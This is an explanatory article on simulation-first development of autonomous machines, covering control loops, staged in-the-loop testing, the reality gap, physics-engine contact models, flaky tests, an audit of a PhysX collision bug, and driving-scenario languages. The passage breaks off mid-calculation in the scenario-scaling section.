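# Simulation-First Development of Autonomous Machines: Simulated Worlds, Scenario Testing and Failures on Real Hardware

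## What does it mean to develop a machine in simulation first?

Simulation-first development means building and testing a machine's software in a simulated world before, and alongside, tests on the physical machine. A simulator is a program that computes how a machine and its surroundings would move and what the machine's sensors would measure. Developers of walking robots, robot arms, drones and driverless cars connect their software to a simulator, let it control the simulated machine, fix the faults they find, and then run the same software on hardware. Many also train the software in the simulator by trial and error, which can take more attempts than a physical robot would survive.

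Simulation-first development assumes that a machine's behaviour in simulation is a guide to its behaviour in the real world. How well simulation predicts real behaviour depends on which parts of the machine the simulator replaces. The easiest way to see these parts is to follow a command through a robot.

### From sensing to motion and back

A four-legged robot stands on a slope. A sensor at the knee, called an encoder, measures the joint's angle, while a sensor in the body measures rotation and acceleration. Neither measures the robot's forward speed, so a program called a state estimator combines the readings to estimate the body's position, tilt and speed. The controller, the software that turns measurements into motor commands many times a second, uses this estimate to set a target, such as a knee angle two degrees wider. Drive electronics convert the target into an electric current that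 turns the motor, a gearbox trades the motor's speed for turning force (torque), and the leg straightens. Engineers call the motor, gearbox and electronics together an actuator. The body rises slightly, the encoder measures a new angle, and a few milliseconds later the cycle begins again.

Many machines nest one such cycle inside another. Khepera, a two-wheeled research robot 5.8 centimetres across, is a simple case. In experiments by Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), a small neural network read the robot's sensors ten times a second and set a target speed V for each wheel. An inner controller compared V with the wheel's actual speed U and adjusted the motor's torque T by a standard rule:

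T ∝ Kp (V − U) + Ki ∫ (V − U) dt + Kd d(V − U)/dt

The first term pushes harder when the current error is larger. The second grows as long as an error lasts, so it overcomes steady resistance such as friction. The third responds to how fast the error is changing, which damps the motion. The constants Kp, Ki and Kd, called gains, set the strength of each term.

A machine that works this way runs in closed loop, meaning that each action changes what it senses next. In open loop, it carries out commands without checking the result. For example, a robot arm replaying a recorded motion may knock over a cup that someone has moved. Feedback lets engineers get accurate motion from inaccurate parts. According to Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, it can combine powerful but imprecise actuators with very precise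 sensors and come close to the strengths of both. However, a wrong measurement produces a wrong correction, which changes the next measurement, so errors can grow.

Tests can also be open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test of a driverless car, engineers play back a recorded drive and check what the software would have done. If the software steers ten centimetres too far left, the next recorded image still shows the road from where the human driver was, so the mistake never grows. In a closed-loop test, the next image shows the road from ten centimetres to the left, and the software has to recover. An input that causes a failure in one kind of test may not cause one in the other, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies.

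### What a simulator offers and what it leaves out

The most obvious advantage is speed. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, cites an earlier experiment in which a real Khepera robot took 65 hours to learn to drive without collisions, because every attempt had to happen in real time. In 1995, Jakobi and colleagues trained simulated Kheperas to avoid obstacles. Each training run consisted of a thousand evaluations of two twenty-second trials, which would have taken a real robot about 11 hours. The simulation took about 40 minutes on a workstation, roughly 17 times faster than real time. Current simulators save far more time because they can simulate thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, as Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*.

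Simulation also lets an engineer replay a fall from the same starting position with one line of code changed. If the simulator is repeatable, the engineer can attribute any difference to that line. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that some simulators give different outcomes on repeated runs of the same test, so a single pass or fail may be partly due to chance.

Simulation also lets engineers run tests that nobody would run for real, such as a child stepping out in front of a fast-moving car, and repeat them many times. Proving statistically that a driverless car causes no more deaths than human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road, and a software change can require new evidence. Finally, the simulator provides the ground truth, meaning the exact position of every object and the force at every contact. Engineers can check the state estimator's estimates against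 these values, which on a physical robot requires separate measuring equipment.

In exchange, every run leaves something out. Aljalbout and colleagues note that most robot simulators assume perfectly rigid links, idealise the joints, use simplified formulas for the physics of touch, and seldom model the battery. Even the Khepera simulation, with its careful measurements, advanced in steps of a tenth of a second and could only approximate two of the three terms in the wheel controller.

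### The ladder of tests

Engineers replace parts of a simulation with real ones in stages because no simulation is complete. The first four stages are called "in the loop", and each is named after what has joined the simulated loop.

| Stage | What is real | What is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing physical; the control method exists as equations | The machine, its sensors and its surroundings |
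| Software-in-the-loop | The program that will run on the machine | The machine, its sensors and its surroundings |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The program and the electronics that run it | Motion, surroundings and the signals fed to the electronics |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The whole vehicle, moving | Some or all of the traffic, people and obstacles |
| Proving ground | The vehicle, the track and the physical obstacles | Nothing by computer; staff stage the situations |
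| Limited deployment | Everything, including the public | Nothing |

Model-in-the-loop testing isolates mistakes in the control method. If an engineer sets a balancing robot's gains too high, each correction overshoots, the swings grow and the robot falls. In the model, the control method is the only possible cause. The robot would also fall in a later test, but the engineer would then have to rule out the code, the wiring and the motors.

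Software-in-the-loop testing brings the faults of real code into the simulation, and such a fault can destroy a rocket. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket had a standard control loop, in which an inertial reference unit measured attitude and velocity and a main computer used the data to swivel the engine nozzles. The unit's software came from Ariane 4. One instruction converted a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which can hold nothing larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number no longer fitted and the unit shut down. Its backup, running identical software, had stopped a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then processed the unit's diagnostic output as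 flight data and swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The overflow could happen only in the actual program, because in an equation the number would simply have been large. Before the launch, nobody had run that program through an Ariane 5 flight on the ground. The project's engineers had run many closed-loop simulations with much of the real equipment, but with software models in place of the two inertial units. They connected the real unit to the main computer only in open-loop tests, which the Board understood to be checks of wiring and low-level communication. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software on a computer with the flight's actual trajectory, and the same failure occurred.

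The engineers had originally planned to include the units but dropped the plan in 1992. They considered the units already qualified, and they doubted that the test electronics could send them signals precise enough for the navigation software, because the units worked in steps of one millisecond and the simulation in steps of six. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still judged the decision a risk, because a system test is meant to check the whole system. It said that a simulator may replace a part only after a careful check that earlier tests have covered that part completely.

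Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the robot's real electronics to a simulated body, which exposes timing problems without risking damage to a physical one. A software simulator can stop its clock while the controller computes, so slow code does no harm there. On the robot's own processor, where the controller may share capacity with image processing, the same code can deliver its command too late.

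Vehicle-in-the-loop testing includes the physical response of brakes, tyres and motors. A car may receive the command to stop on time and still stop a metre late because its brakes build pressure more slowly than their model did. If the pedestrian in front of it exists only as data, nobody is hurt, but those data bypass the car's cameras. Finding out that a low sun washes a pedestrian out of the camera image requires a physical dummy on a proving ground. Even a well-equipped track includes only the situations its staff thought to stage. Tests there can miss, for example, that pedestrians on public roads learn that the car always yields and start walking out in front of it.

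The table's labels are imprecise. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that they do not specify which components are real, since a physical computer can process simulated images and a real car can drive among virtual ones. Their survey therefore records six parts of each experiment separately: the scenario, the other road users, perception, localisation, actuation, and the computer that runs the driving software. ISO, the international standards body, uses a coarser classification in its guidance on virtual test environments, which counts hardware- and vehicle-in-the-loop tests as hybrids. Developers also return to earlier stages, and choose a stage by its cost and the question they want answered.

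In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that the framework calls for simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and sets rules for monitoring vehicles after deployment.

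### The reality gap, false confidence and false alarms

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulation and what happens in the matching physical situation. For example, when a real robot jumps, its battery voltage drops, and its motors lose torque just when the jump requires it most. In a simulator without a battery model, the motors deliver full torque for the same jump.

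Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real worlds, from the performance gap, which belongs to a particular controller. If J is the expected score of a controller π on its task, the performance gap is |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, the absolute difference between its simulated and real scores. Nobody can remove the reality gap, but a controller that copes with the differences may still score nearly the same in both worlds. Because the formula takes the absolute value, it doesn't show whether the controller scored higher in simulation or in reality.

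A simulator can mislead a tester in two opposite ways. It gives false confidence when the simulated machine passes a test that the real one would fail. One simulated Khepera robot learned to circle its arena by turning exactly ninety degrees at every corner, and it scored well. The real robot never turned by quite the same angle twice, so it drifted off the circuit and, because its controller ignored the sensors on one side, ran into things. A simulator gives a false alarm when the simulated machine fails but the real one would not. For example, simplified contact formulas can make a grasp unstable, so that a block slips out of a simulated gripper when physical fingers would hold it.

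False confidence in a simulated pass puts people and hardware at risk, while false alarms send engineers looking for defects in the wrong place. False alarms are also harder to catch, because a team that believes a simulated failure will usually change the controller and never test the original on hardware, where a false pass would soon show up.

### Early history and Doyle's catch

The Khepera experiments came out of evolutionary robotics, a 1990s field whose researchers bred robot controllers by selection. They scored a population of neural networks on a task, combined and mutated the best, and repeated the process. This took so many trials that simulation was hard to avoid. In a 1992 warning quoted by Jakobi and colleagues, the roboticist Rodney Brooks called it "a near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones.

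Jakobi and colleagues tested this warning. They measured how much the Khepera robot's sensors and motors fluctuated, built a simulator from the measurements, and evolved controllers with no noise, noise of the measured size, or noise of twice that size. They did five runs for each noise level on each of two tasks, obstacle avoidance and driving towards a lamp. Then they loaded the controllers onto the real robot and marked out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. Controllers evolved with the measured noise averaged 8 for obstacle avoidance and 7.8 for driving towards the lamp, against 6.2 and 5.6 without noise and 6.8 and 5.4 with double noise.

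Too much noise in the simulator misled evolution, as too little did. One lamp-seeking controller did nearly perfectly in the double-noise simulator but only jittered from side to side in reality. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both its light sensors read just below the level that would drive it forward, and the controller had come to rely on noise to push the readings above that level. The researchers scored the controllers themselves, each average is based on five controllers, and they acknowledged that a Khepera is probably much easier to simulate than most robots. Schultz and colleagues had already studied adding noise in 1990, according to the later paper *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*.

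In 1997 Jakobi proposed modelling only the few interactions that a task requires and varying everything else at random from trial to trial, instead of making the whole simulator accurate. An evolved controller that relied on one of the arbitrary features would succeed in some trials and fail in others, and selection would discard it. The surviving controllers could depend only on features with a counterpart in reality, and they had to tolerate small errors in those. Jakobi also relaxed the standard for crossing the reality gap, so that a controller passed if it did its job on the real robot, even if it moved differently there. Controllers evolved this way let a Khepera robot carry out a simple memory task and steered a second robot, by camera, towards a triangle and away from a square. Roboticists now vary simulator parameters during training on a far larger scale, a method called domain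 randomisation.

Alderson and Doyle, writing about complex networks, observed that simulation and prototyping tools had made it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". In 2016 the safety researcher David Woods applied the remark to autonomous machines under the name Doyle's catch, adding that real conditions are seldom close to ideal and that a system needs robustness to get from the demonstration to the field. Alderson and Doyle defined robustness in terms of a particular property and a particular set of disturbances, so calling a robot robust is not very informative unless both are named. They also argued that making a system work under ideal conditions takes only a small fraction of the complexity needed to keep it working when its parts and surroundings vary. If so, a robot that walks well in a clean simulation may still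 need most of its engineering.

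## How does a simulator compute what happens next?

A robot simulator is built around a physics engine, a program that advances time in small jumps called physics steps. In each step, it works out the forces on every body, moves the bodies, and passes their new positions to the simulated sensors. Each stage introduces some error. Contact is especially hard to compute well, because solid objects that touch exchange large forces over very short distances and times.

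### One physics step

Suppose a simulated four-legged robot is putting down a foot. The engine starts with the angle and speed of every joint and the controller's latest command. A motor model converts the command into torque. In the simplest models, the motor delivers exactly the commanded torque, but real motors often don't.

The engine then detects collisions. A scene with 100 shapes has 4,950 pairs, too many to check in detail, so a quick first pass discards the pairs too far apart to touch and a slower check measures the rest. For each pair in contact, the slower check gives the point of contact, the direction in which the surfaces push apart, and the distance between them, which is negative if they overlap. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the manual for a widely used engine, lists collision detection before the calculation of motor torques. The order does not change the result,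 because collision detection depends only on positions.

The slower check usually needs convex shapes, which have no dents or hollows. A basket is hollow, so developers build it from many convex pieces. If they leave it whole, MuJoCo replaces it with its convex hull, the shape it would have if tightly wrapped, and a robot can no longer put anything inside.

Next, the engine computes the contact forces. They have to satisfy Newton's second law, which for a jointed machine reads:

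M a + c = τ + Jᵀ f

Here a is the acceleration of the joints, M their inertia, c the effect of gravity and rotation, τ the motor torque and f the contact force. Jᵀ converts a force at the foot into turning forces at the hip and knee. The engine has values for everything except a and f, and it must find these two together because the floor's push depends on how the leg would move without it, and the leg's motion depends on the push. If several feet are on the ground, each contact also affects the others. Engines solve the problem by repeated approximation and stop after a set number of rounds or when the answer has nearly stopped changing. Friction limits the sideways force at a contact to μ times the force pressing the surfaces together, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If the foot needs more than that to stay in place, it slips.

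With the acceleration known, the engine updates speeds and then positions. In the simplest scheme, for a step of length h,

v_new = v + h a
q_new = q + h v_new

where v is a joint's speed and q its position. This is called integration. Finally, the simulator produces sensor readings. A simulated encoder returns the joint angle, with noise if an engineer has added some. In Isaac Sim, a robot simulator from the chip company NVIDIA, the physics engine writes the new state into a shared description of the scene, according to NVIDIA's *Physics Simulation Fundamentals*. A controller or the program that draws camera images can then read it, and the next step begins.

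### The time step and the control step

Robot simulators typically use steps of 2 to 5 milliseconds. A body that falls from rest for one second drops 4.905 metres. With 4-millisecond steps, the scheme above gives 4.925 metres, which is 2 centimetres too far. Halving the step halves the error but doubles the computation. Aljalbout and colleagues note that such small errors add up over long tasks. More elaborate schemes are more accurate but need more computation. The Runge-Kutta method in MuJoCo, for example, runs nearly the whole sequence four times per step.

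Changing the time step can also change how objects behave. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* for PhysX, the physics engine inside Isaac Sim, therefore recommends simulating a longer period with several small steps rather than one large one.

A learned controller usually acts less often than the physics engine. In one benchmark that *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines, a policy controlling a simulated arm acted once every 25 physics steps of 2 milliseconds, or 20 times a second. Between actions, the simulated motors kept working towards the last target. A physical event can therefore begin and end between two actions or two camera images.

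### Hard and soft contact

Objects can overlap because a simulator advances time in steps of finite length. If the robot's foot is 1 millimetre above the floor and moving down at half a metre per second, it travels 2 millimetres in a 4-millisecond step and ends up 1 millimetre inside the floor. Engines can reduce the problem by creating contacts slightly before the surfaces meet, which gives the solver time to react, according to NVIDIA's *Collision Behavior Guide*. Some overlaps still occur, and PhysX and MuJoCo deal with them differently.

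PhysX treats contact as hard, meaning that surfaces neither deform nor pass through each other. If f is the force pushing two touching surfaces apart and u is the speed at which they separate, an ideal hard contact satisfies

f ≥ 0, u ≥ 0, f u = 0

so the surfaces can push on each other or move apart, but not both at once. When an overlap occurs anyway, PhysX removes it within a single step, up to a maximum speed that the developer can set. The speed this takes is the depth of the overlap divided by the length of the step. For the foot, 1 millimetre in 4 milliseconds is a quarter of a metre per second, which is a small hop. An overlap of 2 centimetres would take 5 metres per second. NVIDIA covers this problem under the heading "Overlapping objects explode" and advises developers to lower the maximum speed.

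MuJoCo treats contact as soft, like a damped spring. It first computes a target acceleration for the two surfaces,

a_target = −b u − k r

where r is the distance between them (negative for an overlap), k is the stiffness and b the damping. It then blends the target with a_free, the acceleration the surfaces would have without contact, so that the result is roughly d a_target + (1 − d) a_free. The developer sets d between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the contact harder. By default, the spring has a time constant of 20 milliseconds, so it removes an overlap over several steps. The errors are correspondingly gentler. Objects sink slightly into each other, and an object in a gripper can slowly creep sideways.

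MuJoCo's developers regard both models as approximations. They argue that softness suits robots, whose feet and fingertips are often soft by design. They acknowledge that their model assumes every material has recovered its shape before the next contact, so a simulated finger that presses twice into slow-recovering foam meets the same resistance both times. For hard contact with friction, nobody knows a fast way to solve the equations exactly in the worst case, and engines use shortcuts that their makers often document poorly.

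Zhou and colleagues compared the two engines by placing a model of a 10-gram can at 300 positions in a basket and running the simulation. In nearly all of these positions, the can overlapped the basket by at least 5 millimetres. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 metre per second and moved at least 4 centimetres.

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Median speed (m/s) | Median distance (cm) |
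|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, settings of the benchmark | 91% | 8.77 | 155 |
| PhysX, separation limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 | 10 |
| PhysX, separation limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 | 3.7 |
| MuJoCo, default 20 ms time constant | 5% | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| MuJoCo, 8 ms time constant | 42% | 1.99 | 3.8 |

The settings matter at least as much as the type of contact model. PhysX stops throwing the can if it is set to separate the objects slowly, and MuJoCo often throws it if its springs are stiff. But when the researchers kept the 1-metre-per-second limit on separation speed throughout, one policy's success rate at placing objects in a basket fell from 18 of 20 to 10 of 20.

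### Sensors, traffic and the choice of platform

For a camera, the simulator draws the scene from the camera's position, much as a video game does. For lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, the simulator sends out virtual rays and records how far each travels before it hits a surface. Glare, dirt on the lens and missing laser returns appear only if someone has modelled them.

Other road users usually follow scripts. A simulated car drives through a list of points at set speeds and brakes when the gap ahead becomes too short. Simulated people also move in fixed patterns and have a few basic reactions. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can take advantage of wrong assumptions about them. Some developers now replace the drawing program or the scripts with neural networks trained on recordings.

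Developers choose a simulator largely by the type of machine they are building. MuJoCo is common in research on legged robots, arms and hands. Isaac Sim combines PhysX with realistic camera images, and its companion Isaac Lab trains walking and manipulation policies on thousands of simulated copies of a robot in parallel. Developers of wheeled robots and drones often use Gazebo, which connects easily to ROS, a widely used system for passing messages between a robot's programs. For cars, simulating images and traffic generally matters more than simulating contact in fine detail. CARLA is an open-source car simulator built on the Unreal game engine, while AWSIM uses the Unity game engine and is used mainly to test the open-source driving software Autoware.

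Choosing a platform no longer determines the contact model. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes plans to support Newton, a newer engine. Newton can advance a scene with MuJoCo's solver, according to its *MuJoCo Integration*.

### Why the same test can give different verdicts

A program that performs the same operations on the same inputs gives the same result, so a simulation should be repeatable. If it uses random numbers, for example to place objects, engineers fix the seed, the number from which the generator derives its sequence. This only works if every random choice in the program depends on that seed. Zhou and colleagues found that the software that LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, runs on placed some furniture with a generator that did not use the seed.

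The arithmetic can differ too. Computers round every result, so the order of operations matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different processors, or parallel threads that finish in a different order, can add the same forces in different sequences. Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism* guarantees identical results for rigid bodies and jointed machines only on the same hardware and software version, and gives no such guarantee for cloth or soft bodies. MuJoCo's developers guarantee exact repetition only within one version on one type of processor.

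Isaac Lab arranges parallel copies of a scene side by side in one large space, and its *Known Issues* warns that copies far from the centre may respond differently to identical actions. The engine rounds positions more coarsely there because neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 60 micrometres apart a kilometre from the centre, compared with about 0.1 micrometres near it.

These differences are harmless while a robot swings its arm freely. At a contact they can grow quickly, because a tiny change in angle can decide whether a block lands flat or tips over. MuJoCo's developers note that every rigid-body simulator has this sensitivity, as does the real world. Collision settings can also affect whether a run repeats. In the forum post *Is Isaac Sim non-deterministic?*, a user reported that a simulated picking task repeated exactly when the simulator could split the object into at most 32 convex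 pieces, but not when the limit was 64. This is a single report, and the cause is unconfirmed.

The variation often comes from the software under test. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) tested Baidu's driving software Apollo and found that many failures did not recur exactly when the same test was run again, mainly because Apollo did not behave identically each time. The simulator also slowed down over a large number of tests. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), identical tests of a mobile robot could end differently because its neural network took a varying time to compute and messages between its programs arrived with varying delays. Some policies also choose their actions partly at random.

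Engineers call a test flaky if its verdict changes between identical runs. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that between 1% and 5% of its driving tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and that the researchers discarded them. The rate can be much higher for a robot arm. Zhou and colleagues tested one policy on a task with a can and a basket in three runs of 30 attempts each, and it succeeded 23, 24 and 20 times. Of the 37 starting scenes that came up, 15 ended in success on some runs and failure on others.

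Changing simulators can also change the test result. In an example from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the same lane-keeping system drove the same road in three simulators. It failed in Donkey and BeamNG but passed in Udacity. Possible causes include faults in the simulators and poor synchronisation with the test software. Developers who use a simulator as supplied usually cannot find or fix these problems.

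Engineers can repeat each test and report how often it passes, or decide in advance how much variation between runs to accept. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) set a tolerance, then checked whether the paths of cars and pedestrians at a simulated T-junction varied by more than that over repeated runs.

### The SimuGuard audit

Exact repetition also lets engineers find faults in the simulator itself. Zhou and colleagues did this with SimuGuard, a plug-in that records every physics step of a robot-arm benchmark. Their main case comes from RoboTwin 2.0, which uses PhysX with 4-millisecond steps. A policy called LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. In a single step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark wrongly recorded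 a failure. The video could not reveal the error because its cause began and ended between two frames.

SimuGuard looks for contact artefacts, which are motions that start at a contact and that neither the robot nor gravity can explain. It flags an object that has just touched something, is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, and has changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second within one step. Free fall adds only 0.04 metres per second in that time. SimuGuard then discards cases in which the object was falling or riding on something the robot had pushed. Five robotics engineers, who did not know where the clips came from, judged 37 of 40 flagged clips from the can task physically implausible, but none of 20 comparison clips.

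To replay an episode, SimuGuard uses the seed to set up the same starting scene, then sends the simulated motors the same commands again, beginning with the first step. Starting from a saved state partway through does not reproduce the episode, because PhysX stores information about existing contacts that it cannot restore, so objects end up millimetres to centimetres out of place. In one check, replays from the beginning matched the recordings bit for bit in all 96 failures, a total of 2.42 million steps.

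The researchers could then change one setting a tenth of a second before the can flew out, leaving everything before that moment identical. When they limited the separation speed to 1 metre per second, the can stayed in the basket and the episode passed. On this task, the same change turned 18 of the 21 failures that involved an artefact into successes. Making the can ten times heavier fixed 14 of them, and giving the solver more rounds of approximation fixed 12.

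The limit slowed the ejection but did not explain it. PhysX had reported that the can overlapped a piece of the basket wall by 27.5 millimetres, but there was no overlap. The two were 21 millimetres apart at the start of that step, and the can moved less than a millimetre during it. Over 99 artefacts on this task, the median reported overlap was 21.5 millimetres.

The researchers traced the error to a fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection. To find the closest points of two convex shapes, the engine uses a method called GJK, which narrows down the answer through a series of triangles. If a triangle is so thin or small that its area is practically zero, the calculation becomes unreliable, so the engine drops it. Version 5.3.1 of PhysX dropped a triangle with corners a, b and c if

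|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.19 × 10⁻⁷

with lengths in metres. The quantity on the left is four times the square of the triangle's area. For a right-angled triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres it is (0.018 × 0.018)², or about 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, so the engine treated a triangle the size of a thumbnail as if it had no area. The search then stopped early with the wrong points, and a later stage took the gap between the shapes plus the thickness of the wall to be an overlap. The solver removed this false overlap in one step. The usual result was a jump of about 5 metres per second, and the can at 22 metres per second was the most extreme of 37 episodes.

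PhysX 5.4.0 had already lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, which drops such a triangle only if its equal sides are shorter than about 0.35 millimetres. RoboTwin's simulator, SAPIEN, still contained the older version. When the researchers ran the collision code on recorded positions outside the simulator, the old threshold reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced. The new one produced none of them and left four real contacts unchanged.

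Most of the failures that contained an artefact were in five tasks that place objects in thin-walled containers. LingBot-VA failed 44 times on these tasks, and 40 of those failures contained an artefact, compared with 12 of 146 failures on the benchmark's other 45 tasks. An artefact does not always decide the outcome. When the researchers limited the separation speed of only the ejected object for 0.3 seconds, 21 of the 40 failures became successes. However, 10 of the 19 successes that contained an artefact became failures. On the can task, for example, an ejected can may land back in the basket. The success rate on the five tasks rose from 83.1% to 87.3%, much less than if all 40 failures had become successes.

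RoboTwin's scripted expert failed the same way. Before testing a policy on a scene, the benchmark runs this expert, which has access to the exact position of every object, and skips the scene if the expert fails. It skipped 22 scenes on the can task. In 16 of them the expert's demonstration contained an artefact, and 13 of those 16 passed with the limit on. The learned policy was therefore not the cause, and the simulator's error also affected which scenes counted towards the score.

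The researchers then changed the threshold in a copy of the engine and ran new episodes. On the five tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, up from 89 in the original engine, and the number of episodes with an artefact fell from 12 to 0. On 39 other tasks, its score barely changed, from 721 of 780 to 719. A hundred episodes is a small sample, and in the 83 scenes scored in both engines, the policy succeeded in 8 only after the repair and in 2 only before it. A second policy, HyVLA, gives firmer evidence, with 290 successes in 300 episodes after the repair, up from 269 before.

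The repair also made the ranking of five policies match their ranking on a physical robot, whereas the original engine had ranked the fourth-best policy first. This evidence is weaker because each policy had only 30 attempts on the robot, on three tasks instead of five, and the top four scored 24, 23, 21 and 20. On another benchmark, RoboDojo, removing the artefacts did not change the order of eight policies.

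The researchers have so far traced and repaired the fault only in RoboTwin. RoboDojo, which runs PhysX on graphics processors, also produces false contacts, but through different code that does not use the threshold. SimuGuard's flags are less reliable on RoboDojo and on another benchmark, RoboLab, where fewer than a third of them were real, so a person has to check them. On RoboLab, some objects also stuck to an open gripper, a separate fault that remains unrepaired. MuJoCo produced few artefacts, in 2 of 400 episodes on one benchmark and 5 of 300 on another, and none faster than 1.6 metres per second. In one episode, however, it reported a mug 243 millimetres deep in part of a microwave oven, while its own distance calculation gave 1.4 millimetres. The audit covers only the testing of finished policies, but a policy can also learn to exploit such errors during training.

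## How are test scenarios written and run by the thousand in the cloud?

To run a test, a simulator needs a scenario, which describes the place, the conditions, the other road users or objects, and how they behave over time. Most of this way of testing comes from driverless cars, and developers of indoor robots and drones have adopted it.

### One cut-in at four levels of detail

Engineers call it a cut-in when a slower car on a motorway pulls from the next lane into the space ahead of an automated car. They can describe this scenario at four levels.

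| Level | Form | The cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Ordinary language | A slower car moves from the left lane into the space just ahead of the automated car |
| Abstract | Relations that a program can read | Start: other car one lane to the left. End: other car in the same lane, ahead and slower |
| Logical | Parameters with ranges | Gap 10 to 55 m; speed difference 2 to 12 m/s; road friction 0.3 to 0.8 |
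| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Gap 20 m; speed difference 6 m/s; road friction 0.5 |

Menzel and colleagues proposed the functional, logical and concrete levels in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018). They found that ISO 26262, a safety standard for car electronics, makes conflicting demands on scenarios, because experts discussing hazards early in a project need a readable sentence, while a test needs exact values. According to *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023), Neurohr and colleagues later added the abstract level.

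The levels are not sharply separated. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of "concrete", a scenario that fixes values such as the starting gap and one that fixes every vehicle's whole path. Even a concrete scenario normally leaves out the automated car's own behaviour (*The ConScenD Dataset*, 2021), so its outcome is unknown until someone runs it.

Engineers write scenarios in a language that simulators can read. The industry standard is OpenSCENARIO, from the standards association ASAM, which has two forms. ASAM (2026) released version 1.4.0 of the older form, OpenSCENARIO XML, in May 2026. An XML file lists events step by step. For the cut-in, it would contain a lane-change action, lasting, for example, half a second for an aggressive driver, and a trigger that starts the action at a set moment. These files are long, but engineers can reuse them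 in different simulators.

The newer form, OpenSCENARIO DSL, is at version 2.2.0, which ASAM released in March 2026. It describes relations and leaves out the steps. In the style of a published overtaking example, the cut-in would look like this:

```
other.drive() with:
    lane(left_of: ego, at: start)
    lane(same_as: ego, at: end)
    position([10..55]m, ahead_of: ego, at: end)
```

Here "ego" is the automated car. These lines don't specify how the other car changes lanes, so a program has to work out a path. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source program that does this. A logic solver plans the manoeuvre on a coarse grid, a motion planner turns the plan into a drivable path, and a monitor rejects any run that does not match the description. The researchers generated 70 runs from seven descriptions, and all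 of them matched. But runs from the same description were nearly identical, because the solver made each new plan by changing the end of the previous one. When the researchers drew the starting values at random before each plan, the runs varied much more, but some no longer matched the description and others timed out.

Another language, Scenic, describes a scenario as a probability distribution. An engineer can require a second car to be inside an intersection, or to be within 15 metres of the automated car with a probability of at least 80%. Scenic then samples as many concrete situations as the engineer wants. All of these languages require some technical skill. *Bridging Simulation and Usability* (Abouelazm, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) presents a graphical editor for the CARLA simulator that lets safety analysts and policymakers create scenarios without programming.

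### Where scenarios come from

Regulations and standards supply scenarios that every developer has to pass. UN Regulation 157, for example, covers automated lane-keeping systems. ConScenD applied it to recordings of real motorway traffic and published the resulting concrete scenarios as OpenSCENARIO files. Experts add situations from experience, but only those they can imagine.

Driving logs contain realistic details and situations that nobody imagined, but few dangerous moments. Ito and Azumi (2026), in *VAST*, describe a project that monitored intersections with cameras, lidar and weather radar for about six months and obtained 24 edge cases, meaning rare and hazardous situations. When a log is replayed, the other cars also repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the automated car does. If it brakes earlier than in the recording, the car behind may drive into it.

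Crash reports describe events that logs seldom capture. In 2019, Gambi, Huynh and Fraser generated test cases from police reports, and other researchers have used disengagement reports, which record when a human driver had to take over. These reports are text written after the event, so a person or program has to fill in missing speeds and distances.

Generators can produce any number of scenarios through random sampling, optimisation or AI models trained on traffic data. In an interview study discussed below, one engineering manager warned that optimised or AI-generated scenarios can become unrepresentative of real driving. Some newer generators also produce the camera video, which raises the separate question of whether that video can be trusted.

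### From 180 scenarios to 90,000 runs

Suppose an engineer tests the cut-in with ten gaps (10 to 55 metres in steps of 5), six speed differences (2 to 12 metres per second in steps of 2) and three road frictions (0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, from slippery to dry). That makes 10 × 6 × 3 = 180 concrete scenarios. Sensor noise and other random effects can change the outcome, so the engineer repeats each scenario with five seeds, which makes 900 runs. If each run lasts 30 seconds:

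900 × 30 s = 27,000 s = 7.5 hours in sequence
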